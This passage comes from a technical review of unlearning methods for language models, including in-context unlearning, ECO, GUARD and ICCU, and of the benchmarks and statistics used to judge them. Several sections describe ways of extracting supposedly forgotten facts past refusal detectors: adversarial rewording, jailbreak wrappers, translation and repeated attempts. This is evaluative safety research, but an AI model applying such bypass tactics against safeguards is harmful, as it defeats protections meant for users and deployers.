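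Their results look much worse if the goal is to match a retrained model. Before unlearning, the model correctly labelled 96.1% of reviews that mentioned the chosen people but weren't in its training data. A model retrained without reviews of that kind would probably get most of them right too, so 13% is far too low. Similarly, Llama-2-7B answered 26.8% of the hazardous questions correctly before it was fine-tuned on them, about the same as guessing, but only 5.4% with the vectors.

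### Six methods on the same benchmark

Each method had therefore done well on a test chosen by its inventors. In August 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues compared both with four methods that change the weights (*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on all 200 invented authors in TOFU and applied each method to that model. Their version of in-context unlearning places a wrong answer to the question in the prompt, along with correct examples about other authors. A real service would first have to recognise that the question is about a forgotten author.

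Three of the four weight-editing methods are closely related. NPO lowers the probability of the forgotten answers relative to a reference copy of the model, SimNPO does this without the reference copy, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. The fourth is RMU, which was introduced with WMDP.

Gupta and colleagues scored their results with *OpenUnlearning*, a shared toolkit that Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built because researchers kept testing their methods in incompatible ways. The table gives Forget Quality for 2, 10 and 20 forgotten authors, and three other scores for 20. PrivLeak measures how easily one can tell from the model's confidence that it was trained on the forgotten examples, and its ideal value is zero.

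| Method | Forget Quality, 1% | 5% | 10% | Model Utility, 10% | Truth Ratio, 10% | PrivLeak, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.494 | 0.707 | 7.85 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.529 | 0.713 | −1.06 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.495 | 0.718 | −12.31 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.496 | 0.733 | 15.19 |
| In-context unlearning | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.445 | 0.718 | −16.60 |
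| Soft prompts | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.723 | 12.93 |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO stay above 0.91 throughout. In-context unlearning drops below the usual 0.05 threshold at 10%, and soft prompts already do so at 5%. Soft prompts also have less than half the Model Utility of the weight-editing methods, so they damage knowledge the model was supposed to keep. However, the two prompt methods have average Truth Ratio and PrivLeak scores similar to those of the other methods.

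The measures used by the methods' inventors showed no sign of a collapse. For soft prompts, "Forget Accuracy" fell from 64.1% to 60.2% and then to 59.5% as the forget set grew, while accuracy on the retained authors stayed near 61%. Each figure is an average over one system's answers, without any comparison with a retrained model, and adding more questions doesn't by itself raise or lower it.

Gupta and colleagues treat these figures as favourable, but they don't define Forget Accuracy. Bhaila and colleagues use the term for the share of forget-set items the model still gets right, so lower is better. If Gupta and colleagues mean the same thing, the vectors hurt performance on forgotten and retained authors about equally, and there was hardly any selective forgetting even by the method's own measure.

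### Did the prompts get worse?

The same difference between two models gives a lower p-value on 400 questions than on 40, so the falling Forget Quality doesn't show that prompt methods degrade as the forget set grows, contrary to Gupta and colleagues' interpretation.

We can work backwards from each score to the largest gap between the two models' Truth Ratio curves. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the full formula. With N questions for each model, the gap D first becomes

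D_adj = D · √(N/2)

and the p-value is then

p = 2 · (e^(−2·D_adj²) − e^(−8·D_adj²) + e^(−18·D_adj²) − …)

For in-context unlearning at 10%, p is 0.006 and N is 400, which gives a gap of about 0.12. The other gaps follow in the same way:

| Method | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context unlearning | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Soft prompts | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
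| NPO | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The gaps for the prompt methods shrink as the forget set grows, but this doesn't mean that the prompts improved, since two samples of 40 from the same source typically differ by almost 0.2 by chance. The smallest forget set, with 40 questions, was too small to show a difference that is detectable with 400. A gap of 0.12 on 40 questions would have given in-context unlearning a score above 0.9, about the same as NPO's.

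Weight-editing methods can show the same drop. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Llama-2-7B in which NPO falls from 0.79 at 5% to 0.29 at 10%. The implied gap barely changes, from about 0.065 to 0.07.

So the table shows only that, with 20 forgotten authors, the prompt methods are about three to four times as far from the retrained model as NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are. It gives no evidence that the prompt methods got worse as authors were added. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark with both text and images, avoids this confusion by measuring the distance between the two distributions directly. It switched to this measure because the p-value sometimes failed to reflect real differences between models.

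### Adversarial questions for the edited models

In the second half of their study, Gupta and colleagues test whether a model with a high Forget Quality actually withholds the information. A separate language model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote adversarial versions of the 40 questions about two forgotten authors and revised those that failed. A second copy of the same model, trained as a judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Scores above 0.2 counted as leaks.

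| Model | Forget Quality, 1% | Attempts that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

SimNPO's Forget Quality is close to the maximum, yet it leaked in about three quarters of attempts, with rates from 45% to 95% across eight styles of questioning. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a high score on ordinary questions creates a false sense of security. Some of the leaked answers strongly support this conclusion, because they repeat whole sentences from the training data that no model could have guessed.

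The percentages are less reliable. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. In one of these, the model said that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when the training data had a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored this answer 0.739. In the third, the model revealed the right answer, but the judge scored it 0.190, just under the threshold. The researchers chose the ten answers to cover every method and style of questioning, so seven out of ten is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy.

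They also point out that the judge's scores correlate strongly with the word overlap between each answer and the correct one (0.924 over 1,280 answers). This is weak support, because a false answer can share most of its words with the true one, as the answer about the parents probably did.

A bigger problem is that Gupta and colleagues didn't test a retrained model as a baseline, which would also get some answers right. Their main example of a leak is that SimNPO correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but someone who had never heard of him might well guess that from his name.

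They also translated the questions into seven languages without adversarial wording, and only 2.95% of the answers leaked. They measured these leaks by word overlap with the correct answer instead of using the judge. If a model replied in Japanese or Arabic and the reference answer was in English, even a correct reply would have had almost no overlap. The leak rate was zero in Japanese, Arabic and Hindi and highest in German, at 10%.

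Gupta and colleagues left in-context unlearning and soft prompts out of the adversarial test because the Forget Quality of both methods falls almost to zero on larger forget sets. But the test used the smallest set, where the two methods scored 0.405 and 0.266, well above 0.05. We therefore don't know whether they would have leaked more than the edited models.

### Whether matching a retrained model matters

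Thaker and colleagues objected that users never have a retrained model to compare a system with. If so, a low Forget Quality may not matter to them. SimNPO's results strengthen the objection, since the model leaked despite a near-perfect score.

The objection is also strong on practical grounds. Dorna and colleagues excluded from their tuning any measures that need a retrained model, because developers can't realistically obtain one.

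Even so, users can notice some differences from a retrained model without having one for comparison. If a chatbot discusses every novelist except Orrell, a user may guess that she asked to be forgotten. Such a guess does little harm when the topic is weapons, but a private person may have wanted to avoid this kind of attention. An attacker can also train comparison models on similar data, as Pawelczyk and colleagues did for their test, although this is expensive for large models.

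The retrained model also shows how many correct answers to expect from guesswork. *Nullify*, published in October 2026, includes this baseline. Its method keeps the weights frozen and adds a correction to the model's internal numbers as the model reads the question. Zhai and colleagues calculate the correction so that it nearly vanishes for questions about retained authors and pushes answers to other questions towards "I don't know". On Llama-2-7B, the method reached a Forget Quality of 0.96 at 5% and 0.58 at 10%, with the same Model Utility as the retrained model. Methods that leave the weights unchanged can therefore behave much like a retrained model, and the poor scores of the two prompt methods must have another cause.

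Zhai and colleagues also ran about 11,200 adversarial prompts of six kinds and counted how often an answer contained the correct fact:

| Questions | Untouched model | Retrained model | *Nullify* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, average of six kinds | 39.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Plain | 97.5% | 8.5% | 25.3% |

The averages are identical, but *Nullify* leaked more than the retrained model on four of the six kinds and less on the other two. On plain questions it leaked three times as often as the retrained model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that *Nullify* suppresses the answers only while the correction is running.

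Dorna and colleagues tested how well such measures detect knowledge by training 30 small models with the facts to be forgotten and 30 without, then checking how reliably each of 12 measures separated the two groups. The Truth Ratio, on which Forget Quality is based, did best, scoring 0.95 where 0.5 is chance. It did much worse, scoring 0.43 out of 1, when they briefly trained unlearned models on the forgotten facts, because many of these models regained the facts faster than a model that had never known them. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that also process images, where the test behind Forget Quality best separated models with and without the knowledge but was less robust than the Truth Ratio itself.

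Whether a prompt method needs to match a retrained model depends on what the developer has promised. The retrained model is the right standard if the developer promised that the model would behave as though it had never seen some data, and both prompt methods fail that standard with 20 authors. If the developer promised only that users won't get the information, the leak rate under plain and adversarial questions is a better measure, with a retrained model as the baseline where a benchmark makes retraining practical.

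## A detector that distorts questions about the forgotten topic

A trained prompt precedes every question, so it can also worsen the answers to harmless ones. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this with a method called ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts). A small classifier first detects whether a question concerns the forgotten topic. If it does, the system adds noise to the vectors that represent the question, and the unchanged model answers the garbled version. All other questions reach the model as typed.

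### How the distortion works

The detector is itself a small language model, fine-tuned to estimate p(f | x), the probability that question x belongs to the forget set. Let e be the vectors for the question's word fragments, τ a threshold and σ the strength of the noise. The main model then receives

- Corrupt(e; σ) if p(f | x) ≥ τ
- e otherwise

Each vector contains thousands of numbers, and Liu and colleagues found that disturbing just the first one was enough. On TOFU, a second small model picks out the names in the question so that the noise is added to their vectors. If someone asks where Tamsin Orrell was born, the vectors for her name no longer match anything the model learned, and it answers as if she were a stranger. In a real example from the study, the model was asked to name the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. It replied "Rohan Miller" instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

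If σ is too small, the model still recognises the name, and if σ is too large, the answers may stop making sense. Liu and colleagues choose σ to minimise the distance between the system's scores and those of a retrained model:

d(σ) = (1/K) · Σ |mᵢ(σ) − vᵢ|

Here mᵢ(σ) is the system's score on the i-th of K measures, and vᵢ is an estimate of the retrained model's score. It has to be an estimate because a developer who had the retrained model wouldn't need ECO. For four-choice questions, vᵢ is 0.25, the expected score from guessing.

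Training normally works backwards through the whole model to calculate how each number affects the loss. With only one number to tune, it is easier to try a slightly larger and a slightly smaller value and see which does better:

g = [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] ÷ 2μ

new σ = σ − η · g

The constant μ is the size of the trial change, and η scales the step. Suppose σ is 1.0 and μ is 0.1, and the model gets 41% of the hazardous questions right when σ is 0.9 and 37% when it is 1.1. The distances from 25% are 0.16 and 0.12, so g is −0.2. With η at 0.5, σ rises to 1.1, and the procedure repeats from there. The procedure requires only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

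### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to choose τ is to pick the value that gives the fewest misses and false alarms on a separate set of labelled questions. Liu and colleagues also tried conformal prediction, a statistical method that starts from an error rate α the developer is willing to accept. Each of n calibration questions gets a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label, so a high score means the classifier was badly wrong. With the scores sorted from smallest to largest, the cut-off is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

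With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the method keeps every label that scores 0.70 or less on a new question, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30. The system distorts the question if "forget" is one of the kept labels. It therefore distorts a question with a 35% chance of being about Orrell, even though the classifier gives a 65% chance that the question is not about him.

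The 18th score is the right cut-off because the score of a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions relative to the 19 old scores. There is therefore at least an 18 in 20 chance that the new score won't exceed the cut-off and the method will keep the correct label.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a rare topic, because it covers all questions together. If one question in 20 concerns the forgotten topic, a detector could miss every one of them and still be right 95% of the time. A developer who worries mainly about misses would have to calibrate only on questions about the forgotten topic. The guarantee also holds only if users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the calibration set.

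Liu and colleagues tested the options on a deliberately undertrained WMDP detector, which had seen 100 biology questions, 100 on cybersecurity and only two on chemistry:

| Rule | Hazardous questions missed | Harmless test questions flagged | General benchmark questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| More probable label wins | 26.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| Tuned threshold | 27.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Conformal prediction | 12.5% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

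Conformal prediction more than halved the misses compared with the tuned threshold, but it raised false alarms on general questions from about 1 in 330 to 1 in 12. That false alarm rate may be acceptable when the topic to forget is weapons, but probably not when it is one novelist.

### Why a stock refusal is not forgetting

With an accurate detector, a developer could skip the noise and return a fixed refusal. Liu and colleagues accept that this would deal with the risks they are concerned about. They distort the question anyway because they want to match the outputs of a retrained model, which would be very unlikely to give a fixed refusal. A model trained without any text about Orrell hasn't been trained to refuse questions about her either, so it guesses.

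*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later method that also begins with a detector, includes an example about the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors. When asked for the father's profession, the original model correctly answers that he is a civil engineer. The retrained model gives a fluent but wrong answer, that he is a respected teacher. An output filter replies "I'm not sure."

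They also scored an idealised output filter that catches every forgotten answer and blocks nothing else. On Llama-2-7B with two authors forgotten, the filter's answers shared no words with the forgotten ones, while the retrained model's overlap was 0.41. The filter's Forget Quality was 0.0002, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. On two other small models, the filter scored lower than the untouched model.

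Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, tried to isolate the effect of refusing by keeping the same detector and changing only what follows a match. Their own method, GUARD-IT (unrelated to *GUARD*), changes the model's internal numbers to steer it away from the forgotten material, while the alternative adds an instruction to refuse. On Llama-3.2-1B with two authors to forget, GUARD-IT had a Forget Quality of 0.77 and the refusal instruction had 0.003. But the model largely ignored the instruction, so this tests instructions more than refusals. Its answers still had a word overlap of 0.80 with the forgotten ones, which a fixed refusal would have reduced to almost nothing.

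So refusing fails the output-matching standard, and anyone who defines unlearning by that standard shouldn't call a refusal forgetting. But the alternative may not be better for users. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, *GUARD* answered that he is unemployed. The father is fictional, but about a real person this would be a confident falsehood, and "I'm not sure" would be a much better reply. A plausible wrong answer does avoid revealing that the topic is off limits, although *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) warns that suppressing an answer doesn't by itself hide what the developer wanted forgotten.

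Many of ECO's distorted answers are implausible. When asked which awards an author had won, the model replied "? I'm just an award giver." It answered another question with "[I need help]" and a third with an empty reply. A retrained model wouldn't give any of these answers.

### ECO on invented authors

On TOFU, Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of distortion, adding random noise and setting numbers to zero. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with 20 authors forgotten. The two middle columns show how much probability the model gives the forgotten answer and how much its own answer overlaps with the forgotten one. NPO edits the weights, and the version shown here adds training on the retain set.

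| System | Forget Quality | Probability of forgotten answer | Word overlap | Model Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.000 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.626 |
| Retrained | 1.000 | 0.148 | 0.395 | 0.610 |
| Instruction | 0.000 | 0.824 | 0.504 | 0.488 |
| NPO | 0.078 | 0.121 | 0.238 | 0.500 |
| ECO, random noise | 0.581 | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.623 |
| ECO, zeroing | 0.967 | 0.100 | 0.307 | 0.624 |

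Zeroing comes close to the retrained model in every column. Random noise comfortably passes the Forget Quality test, but it makes the forgotten answer about 500 times less probable than the retrained model does. The test doesn't detect this because the noise also makes the wrong answers improbable.

The kind of distortion mattered in Liu and colleagues' tests on TOFU but not in those on copyrighted text, although they write that their method is insensitive to it. When they reused one noise strength and added the noise to the largest numbers in each vector, Forget Quality on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.92 when forgetting two authors to 0.0000 when forgetting 20. Zeroing the same numbers instead scored 0.98 with 20 authors. In the appendix, they recommend that developers search for the best distortion for each task.

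Model Utility hardly changed because the detector made no mistakes on TOFU. It had trained on all the questions about the forgotten authors, and the test used the same questions. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that the forget set fully defines what the model should forget. The result therefore shows how well distortion imitates a retrained model when detection is perfect, but it is little evidence of how well detection works.

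ECO did much worse when Turani and colleagues tested it on newer Llama models. Their Memorization score rises as a model forgets, and a retrained model gets about 0.61 with two authors forgotten. ECO scored 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08 on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. It also lowered the smallest model's utility from 0.60 to 0.50. A detector that lets harmless questions through can't cause such a loss, so theirs probably flagged many harmless questions. Turani and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned ECO as carefully as its inventors did. Even so, ECO's near-perfect scores don't seem to carry over automatically to a new set-up.

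### One hundred models

For WMDP, Liu and colleagues tuned the noise once, on Zephyr-7B, with 100 questions and answers that GPT-4 had written in the style of the benchmark. They then used the same setting on 100 models with between 0.5 billion and 236 billion parameters. The table shows the smallest and largest of the five models in their main comparison, with percentages of correct answers:

| Model and method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | General subjects |
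|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 29.7 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, ECO | 24.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2, original | 76.5 | 57.4 | 48.9 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2, instruction | 54.4 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2, ECO | 23.2 | 27.0 | 23.8 | 74.7 |

ECO brought every model's score close to 25%, including the scores of 22 models that specialise in biology, chemistry or programming. Thaker and colleagues' simple filter had left the score on hazardous biology at 47.5%. An instruction to answer wrongly can produce a telltale score below chance. ECO avoids this because a model that reads a garbled question can only guess.

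The experiment is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because all of them use the same detector. It shows a hundred times that noise confuses a language model, but it tests the detector only once. It does support the claim that the method needs little computation. A developer can put an existing detector in front of a bigger model without training anything, and checking a question took no more than 21 milliseconds in most of the timing tests.

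Liu and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of one subject while keeping related ones. When the target included law, RMU lowered the jurisprudence score from 74.1% to 37.0%, while ECO left it at exactly 74.1%. ECO's unchanged score is a little hard to reconcile with the appendix, where the law detector wrongly flags 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions. If the model had guessed on those eight, its score should have dropped by three or four points.

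### What the detectors had learned

Liu and colleagues report that a WMDP detector trained only on synthetic questions missed 0.9% of the real hazardous questions and flagged 0.7% of 41,297 questions from general benchmarks. But the benchmark's standard format begins with a line that names the subject, such as biology, which real users don't include in their questions. Thaker and colleagues had found that the first detectors relied on this line and ignored the question itself.

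Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and trained a new detector without the line, using 3,000 synthetic questions based on the benchmark's documents. It is unclear from the paper which published error rates belong to the new detector.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that the benchmarks encourage such mistakes. A method that processes questions before the model sees them has to be fitted to some questions, and if the benchmark supplies no separate set for this, researchers end up looking at the test questions. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% relied on fixed sets of questions to forget and to retain.

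Liu and colleagues tested the TOFU detector on unfamiliar wording by having people rewrite the questions. It missed 1.5% of the rephrased questions, 2.5% of those cut down to keywords and 7.5% of those wrapped in text typical of attempts to get round a safeguard. Training the detector on varied questions written by another language model reduced the last figure to 1.75%. The variations included no questions in other languages, which a detector may also miss.

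The tests on copyrighted text used OLMo-7B, an open model, fine-tuned to reproduce either the first Harry Potter book or BBC news articles. Its continuations were scored on four measures of similarity to the originals, and the scores were compared with those of a model without that fine-tuning. ECO reduced the average difference from 71.2 to 1.5 for the news and from 74.7 to 2.1 for the book. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.7% of other news articles and 0.7% of passages from other books.

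These tests also showed a drawback of leaving the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning on the news articles had lowered the model's general score from 59.2 to 53.3. The score stayed at 53.3 with ECO, because the method can hide what the model learned from the articles but can't undo the damage from fine-tuning.

### Restricting words instead of distorting questions

*GUARD*, published in May 2025, shares an author with the ECO study and also starts with a detector, but it leaves the question intact and interferes with the answer. It has three steps:

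1. A very small classifier reads the averages of a language model's internal numbers for the question and decides whether it concerns the forget set.
2. If so, the system searches the stored forget set for the answer closest in meaning to the question. On TOFU, GPT-4o-mini then picks out the key phrases to forbid.
3. While the model writes, the system keeps the seven most promising partial answers, a technique called beam search. It discards any that ends in a forbidden phrase, or in a word whose similarity in meaning to one reaches 0.5 on a scale up to 1.

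Each surviving partial answer has a cost, which Deng and colleagues define as

cost = −log P(next fragment) + penalty

The penalty is infinite for a forbidden phrase, and for other words it grows with their similarity to forbidden ones. Suppose the model has written "Tamsin Orrell was born in" and gives "Whitby" a probability of 0.6 and "Leeds" 0.1. Their negative log probabilities are 0.5 and 2.3, and without restrictions the model picks "Whitby" because its value is lower. Forbidding "Whitby" makes its value infinite, so the answer may well continue with "Leeds".

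The answers look much more natural than ECO's, and they overlap with the forgotten answers about as much as a retrained model's do. With two authors forgotten, the overlap on Llama-2-7B was 0.39, compared with 0.41 for the retrained model. Model Utility didn't change. Forget Quality was 0.165, better than every other method in the comparison, which didn't include ECO.

Forget Quality fell to 0.00002 with ten authors and 0.0000006 with 20. Deng and colleagues still call these results excellent because most of the alternatives did worse or ruined the model. As with the prompt methods, the drop mostly reflects the larger number of questions. The largest gap between the Truth Ratio curves, calculated from the scores, is about 0.25 with two authors, 0.24 with ten and 0.19 with 20. In the ECO study, the zeroing variant had a gap of about 0.035 with 20 authors.

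With two authors forgotten, Deng and colleagues also tried forbidding every word of the stored answer instead of selected phrases. The overlap fell from 0.39 to 0.02, but Forget Quality stayed at 0.165.

Deng and colleagues also tested *GUARD* on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. Verbatim recall of the articles to be forgotten fell from 58.4 to 4.3 and knowledge of them from 63.9 to 4.9, with no loss on retained articles. They count both drops as successes, but a model retrained without those articles scores 20.8 and 33.1, so *GUARD* suppresses more than it should. On PrivLeak, where the ideal score is zero, *GUARD* scored 109.6 and the untouched model −99.8. They concede this weakness but doubt that the measure is reliable on news from different periods.

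Unlike ECO, *GUARD* has to find the right answer in its store after it detects a question, and if it picks the wrong one, it forbids the wrong words. With 20 authors, the detector caught 99% of rephrased questions and the basic search found the right answer for 90.7%. If the two kinds of error are independent, about one rephrased question in ten gets either no restriction or one meant for another answer. A second ranking step raised the search's accuracy to 96.4%. As with in-context unlearning, the developer has to keep the data the model is supposed to have forgotten.

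### When the detector misses

If the detector in ECO, *GUARD* or GUARD-IT misses a question, that question reaches the unchanged model. In ECO's TOFU experiment, the unchanged model's answers about the 20 forgotten authors had a word overlap of 0.97 with the training answers, so the user gets the forgotten fact almost word for word.

Low miss rates also add up when someone keeps trying. If the detector independently missed each new wording 1.5% of the time, someone who tried 50 wordings would have about a 53% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the misses won't be independent, since some facts will be easier to reach than others. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't address determined attackers, and suggest training the detector against attacks. They also recommend running it over every part of a long prompt, because it can process only a limited amount of text at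 once.

Turani and colleagues measured how often their detector responds. It recognised 86% of plain questions about forgotten authors and 74% when they wrapped the questions in seven known styles of attack. It also flagged 1% of unrelated text. Overall, the answers still revealed less than with the detector off, with an overlap of 0.37 compared with 0.63.

Like other guardrails, these methods don't protect published or leaked weights, which anyone can run without the detector. Liu et al. and Turani et al. therefore limit their methods to models that a developer serves through an interface.

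## Refusal rules that grow with each deletion request

Liu et al. and Deng et al. trained each detector for one fixed forget set. But a developer who runs a chatbot for years gets deletion requests one after another, and has to carry out each new request without undoing the earlier ones. Researchers call this continual unlearning.

### Why repeated weight edits are costly

A developer who unlearns by changing the weights has to fine-tune the model again for each deletion request. Each round changes weights that earlier rounds also changed, so it can bring back facts the model had stopped giving, and it usually reduces the model's general ability somewhat. According to *FIT to Forget* (2026), simply repeating an unlearning method often degrades a model rapidly.

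In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Junbeom Kim and colleagues tracked how models declined over 20 successive deletion requests. NPO made the model practically unusable after a few requests. With RMU, the model's utility gradually fell to about 75% of the original, and it still leaked much of the material it was meant to forget.

In *ICCU*, published in May 2026, Ruihao Pan and Suhang Wang made Qwen3-14B unlearn hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn. After the third request, its score on general subjects had fallen from 74.7% to 59.9% with RMU and to 25.1% with NPO, which is what guessing would give. They don't report scores after the first request alone, so some of this damage may come from poor tuning rather than repetition.

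Newer methods reduce the damage. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes one that removes the part of each new weight change that would interfere with earlier deletions. On TOFU and another benchmark, unlearning methods preserved more utility with this step than without it, and forgetting was no weaker. But the developer still has to run a round of training for every request.

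Adding an entry to a list requires no training and can't damage the weights. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026), the simplest version, turns each item to be withheld into a vector and stores it. It then refuses any question whose vector is similar enough to a stored one. The model that produces the vectors needs training only once, on pairs of questions that mean the same and pairs that merely look alike. Bae and colleagues contrast this with *GUARD*, whose classifier needs retraining for every new forget set, and with filters that list all the forgotten items in a prompt, which eventually becomes too long.

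### From a deletion request to a rule

ICCU also stores vectors, but it adds a readable rule to each one. It processes a deletion request in three steps:

1. An existing language tool turns every question in the request into a vector, and a standard clustering method groups questions with similar meanings.
2. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes one sentence describing what they have in common. One rule from WMDP covers requests for "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents".
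3. The system stores each rule with the average vector of its group, called the centroid, and discards the questions.

Every user's question then goes through two checks. The first measures the distance from the question's vector q to the nearest centroid c:

d = 1 − q · c

Both vectors have length 1, so d is 0 when they point the same way and grows as the meanings diverge. If d is above a threshold τ, the model answers normally. Otherwise a language model checks whether any of the three nearest rules applies to the question, replying only yes or no. If it replies yes, the user gets a refusal.

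Suppose the list contains a rule about Tamsin Orrell's family and birthplace, and τ is 0.35. The question "Where did Orrell grow up?" might have a distance of 0.15 and go on to the second check, where the model classifies it as covered by the rule. A question about famous people from Whitby might have a distance of 0.30 and also go on to the second check, but the model should classify it as not covered because it isn't about Orrell.

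Pan and Wang say they set τ so that 95% of the questions in a request fall within it. When a later request needs a larger value, they raise τ for the whole list. One request with widely scattered questions can therefore enlarge the area covered around every earlier group.

### Results on WMDP and over 20 requests

On WMDP, there were three successive deletion requests, one for each hazardous subject. The table shows the percentage of questions each system refused. The "simple filter", from Thaker and colleagues, checks whether a question would suit a college exam.

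| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, simple filter | 47.0 | 59.6 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, ICCU | 96.0 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, simple filter | 39.5 | 63.7 | 32.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, ICCU | 96.8 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 |

ICCU performs far better, but the test favours it because Pan and Wang built the rules from the same questions they used to test it. Bae and colleagues reworded their test questions because a system that stores questions can easily recognise exact copies.

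The reported false alarm rate may also be too low. In the appendix, the distance check alone flags exactly 5.0% of the general questions in most settings, and in most of the other settings it catches exactly 95.0% of the hazardous questions. The stated way of choosing τ wouldn't produce this pattern, which suggests that Pan and Wang set τ partly with the general questions they later used for testing.

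On Llama-3-8B, the second check reduced needless refusals on general subjects from 5.0% to 3.1%, but it also let more hazardous questions through. Of the 408 chemistry questions, the distance check alone missed about 3, and the two checks together missed about 27. A developer worried about weapons might prefer to leave out the second check. Dropping the distance check instead would be a mistake, because with the second check alone, the model refused 27.4% of general questions. It evidently tends to find a match when given a list of forbidden topics.

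For the longer test, Pan and Wang split 100 of TOFU's invented authors into 20 requests of five authors each, and the list grew to 400 rules. The refusal rate for each request stayed within 0.02 of its starting value as later requests arrived, and nearly all of these rates were between 0.95 and 1.00. This stability follows largely from the design, because a new rule doesn't alter older ones and can interfere only by pushing one out of the nearest three or by raising τ.

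Over-refusal on questions about the other 100 authors rose from 2% after the first request to 5% after the last, with most of the rise in the first five requests. If each request had blocked a random 2% of harmless questions, the total would have reached 33%, so the rules mostly flag the same few questions. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from 100 authors in one benchmark what would happen with 100,000 real people, many of whom share names, employers and home towns.

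Pan and Wang also tried combining the rule check and the answer in one model call, which saves time. On TOFU, the model writes a verdict along with an answer written "as if no rules existed", and if the verdict is yes, the software replaces the answer with "I don't know." The model may therefore write out the forgotten fact in full before the software discards it. Pan and Wang state that the knowledge remains in the weights and that the rules only suppress it.

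### The same questions in other languages

*ICCU* tests a rival detector, a classifier that Pan and Wang trained on the internal numbers a language model produces for each question, much like the trained head in the original filter study. They then machine-translated the TOFU questions. The table gives the percentage of questions refused when the forget set contains 20 authors.

| Questions | Classifier, forgotten authors | Classifier, other authors | ICCU, forgotten authors | ICCU, other authors |
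|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | 100.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.6 |
| English, reworded | 92.0 | 0.2 | 94.0 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | 71.7 | 1.0 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| French | 49.2 | 0.1 | 93.8 | 1.8 |
| Italian | 17.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 1.4 |
| Portuguese | 11.5 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 11.3 | 0.2 | 94.5 | 4.9 |
| Chinese | 6.7 | 0.6 | 90.7 | 27.7 |

The classifier recognised every English question it had trained on, but only about one in nine of the same questions in Russian. With two authors forgotten, it caught only one in five in Russian. A developer who tested it only in English would have thought it worked perfectly. Its false alarm rate in other languages was low because it hardly flagged anything.

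ICCU does better because the tool that produces its vectors was built for many languages and gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. In Chinese, however, it refused more than a quarter of the questions about authors it should have discussed, so people asking in Chinese would get much worse service from the same list of rules. Pan and Wang suggest that this happens because the vectors for the two groups of authors overlap in Chinese.

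When Pan and Wang wrapped the English questions in two well-known kinds of jailbreak text, ICCU still refused 94% and 95% of them with 20 authors. The wrapping doesn't change what the question is about, so it hardly moves the vector away from the centroids.

Weight editing has a language problem of its own. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, made models unlearn facts in one language and tested them in up to 173 other combinations of language and script. They measured how much of the knowledge was left with

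R = (p_U − p_O) ÷ (p_FT − p_O)

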